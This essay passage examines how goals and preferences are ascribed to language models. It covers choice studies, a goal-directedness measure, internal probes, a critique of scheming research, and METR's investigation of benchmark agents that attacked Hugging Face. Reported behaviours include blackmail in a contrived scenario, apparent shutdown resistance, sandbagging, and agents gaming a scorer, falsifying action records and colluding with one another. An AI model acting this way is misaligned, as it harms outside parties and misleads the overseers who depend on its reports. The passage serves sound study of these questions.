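Another result shows how much the ascribed goals depend on the method. From the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. An economist who studies only choices would trust the calculation over the denial. But both the choices and the denial are answers to questions, and neither shows what the model would do if it were allocating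 ambulances.

### Choosing a task and then having to do it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines what twenty leading models from ten providers do, as well as what they say they prefer. The models chose between pairs of tasks and then had to carry out the one they chose. They chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and all twenty had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from various occupations. The researchers made the models act on their choices because most earlier studies had asked for preferences without consequences, and an earlier study had found a substantial gap between the values models state and what they do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the size of this gap.

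Knowing that a model prefers short tedious tasks is useful, since it may put less work into a job it would have avoided, and users don't have to decide whether it finds the job boring. Friedman could use the result as it stands to predict choices between similar tasks. Agreement among models from ten providers is harder to interpret. It might come from similar training data, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest for the similarities they found, or from training to be helpful, and we would expect different things of a model trained in a new way depending on which explanation is right.

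### Does the model try?

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill or because it isn't trying. We met this difficulty with the boy who gave the wrong change. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's skills first. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R\*] − E[R₀])

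where E[R] is the model's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the score from acting at random, and E[R\*] is the score it would get if it made full use of its skills. A GD of 1 means that it did as well as it could, even if it did badly.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* includes a task in which a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. The researchers tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only job, then simulated the tower task 10,000 times with errors of that size to estimate the average height it could reach if it measured as well as it can. Goal-directedness (GD) is the fraction of the possible gain over choosing blocks at random that the model achieves. If random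 blocks make a tower of 15 cm, the model could reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm, its GD is 2/3.

In tests of eight models available in early 2025 on four tasks, most did not make full use of their skills. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

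The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and on a further test of how often a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. So a model's score on one task helps predict how it will do on another, which is what Dennett asks of an ascription. But the tasks all involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say it would take hundreds of tasks in many fields to establish that the measure has predictive power.

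Their measure covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly. A model that takes only one measurement could then be sensibly pursuing two goals, like a driver who takes a slower road for the scenery. Its low score would be correct, but lack of effort would be the wrong explanation.

### Reading beliefs and preferences from inside

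Researchers can study a language model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from the numbers passing through the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of each outcome from the model's internal activity as it read the outcome's description. In the larger models, the probes' predictions came close to the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices.

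*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe learned to predict which of two tasks each model would choose, and scored harmful tasks below harmless ones. When the researchers had a model play an evil character, the order reversed. The reversal is better evidence for mentalism than the first result, because it shows that the internal signal follows what the model favours in its current role, and not only a fixed property of the task such as harmfulness. The statement "this model prefers harmless tasks" is therefore incomplete unless we also say which character the model is playing.

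A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves through a text-based grid world where the best action in every position is known. The researchers estimate the agent's beliefs from its internal activity and its own reports, and its preferences from its actions. They then check whether its actions fit these beliefs and preferences taken together. This partly avoids the problem we had with the driver, where we had to infer beliefs and desires from the same choice. But when the researchers edited internal states that their probes could read very well, the edits affected the agent much less than one might expect if it acted on those states. As with the critic in CoinRun, what we can read most easily inside a system may not be what determines its actions.

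*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with changes to the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve one goal in order to achieve another. It did worse on harder tasks, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to its task could distract it. Predictions based only on the assigned goal may therefore fail in real surroundings, which contain many such distractions.

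### Loose talk about scheming

The studies above mostly ascribe modest goals, but studies of scheming ascribe more ambitious ones, such as deceiving the developers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers reported striking signs, such as a chimpanzee calling a swan a "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that its trainers had been unintentionally prompting it.

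Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes and uses too few control conditions. They also think it lacks a clear theory and describes its results in mental terms that the results don't justify. In one study, for example, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but the model may only have been following instructions. In another study, a model resorted to blackmail in a story written so that it had hardly any other way to reach its goal.

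In some studies, a model appears to resist being switched off because it has conflicting instructions. One good control proposed for these studies is to tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the wavering in the shutdown studies is not evidence of a wish to survive.

They also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. We learn little from his performance about what he wants or how he will behave off the stage. The reversal under an evil persona fits this comparison well. But a model used in a company also plays a part someone has written for it, so we may care more about the character's goals than the actor's.

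Summerfield and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a tendency that misleads people about animals and machines. Dennett offered it as a strategy justified by how well it predicts, and he would also have rejected a motive that no control condition could refute. Their criticism applies to careless uses of the stance and does not settle whether any AI model schemes.

One test is to change a single feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as the ascribed motive implies. *Why did my model do that* reports that this was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a motive, and uses it without looking inside the models. In one case, the paper attributes a deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's wanting to be consistent with its own past. It warns that it can be hard to tell what a change to the prompt has changed, and so recommends checking with several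 methods.

### A motive for a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's early news report, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents did it to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked.

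The evidence included about 1,300 records of individual agents, with the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and many had concluded this. They had also found out how to produce the expected answers, but they lacked a way to make those answers look legitimate, which they thought necessary because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. This belief was false, since OpenAI had not included such a check. The explanation depends heavily on the false belief, as Dennett's explanation of a person's behavior would. Without it, we would expect the agents to hand in their answers without trying to make them look legitimate.

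We can set out what the possible motives predict:

| Ascribed motive | The agent has the answer but expects a check on how it got it | The agent has the answer and knows that there is no check |
|---|---|---|
| To get hold of the answers | It stops | It stops |
| To learn how to satisfy the scorer | It keeps investigating the scorer | It hands in the answer |
| To help the other agents | It joins in what they are doing | It joins in if they still want help |

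The agents' behaviour fits the motive METR ascribes to them and counts against the one in the early report. But it also fits a wish to help the other agents, which METR thinks played a part. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined the attack. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, though other agents had sometimes argued that they had little left to lose. One researcher pointed out that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so joining in may have been closer to a habit than a goal.

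An AI system's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its goals, but it is uncertain how reliable that reasoning is. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. However, METR found that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to alter their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to mislead.

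METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, because most were too long for people to read in the time available. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that its AI readers had given a misleading picture. So the large number of records protects less than it seems to against the mistake the apes' trainers made.

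The ascription usefully predicts that similar agents would be less inclined to attack anyone if their tasks were possible and they knew how the scorer worked, but it doesn't predict what they would do for a larger prize. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and where those motives came from. The second column of the table would be a natural place to start, but METR could not question the main model involved. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted its own researchers' access to it.
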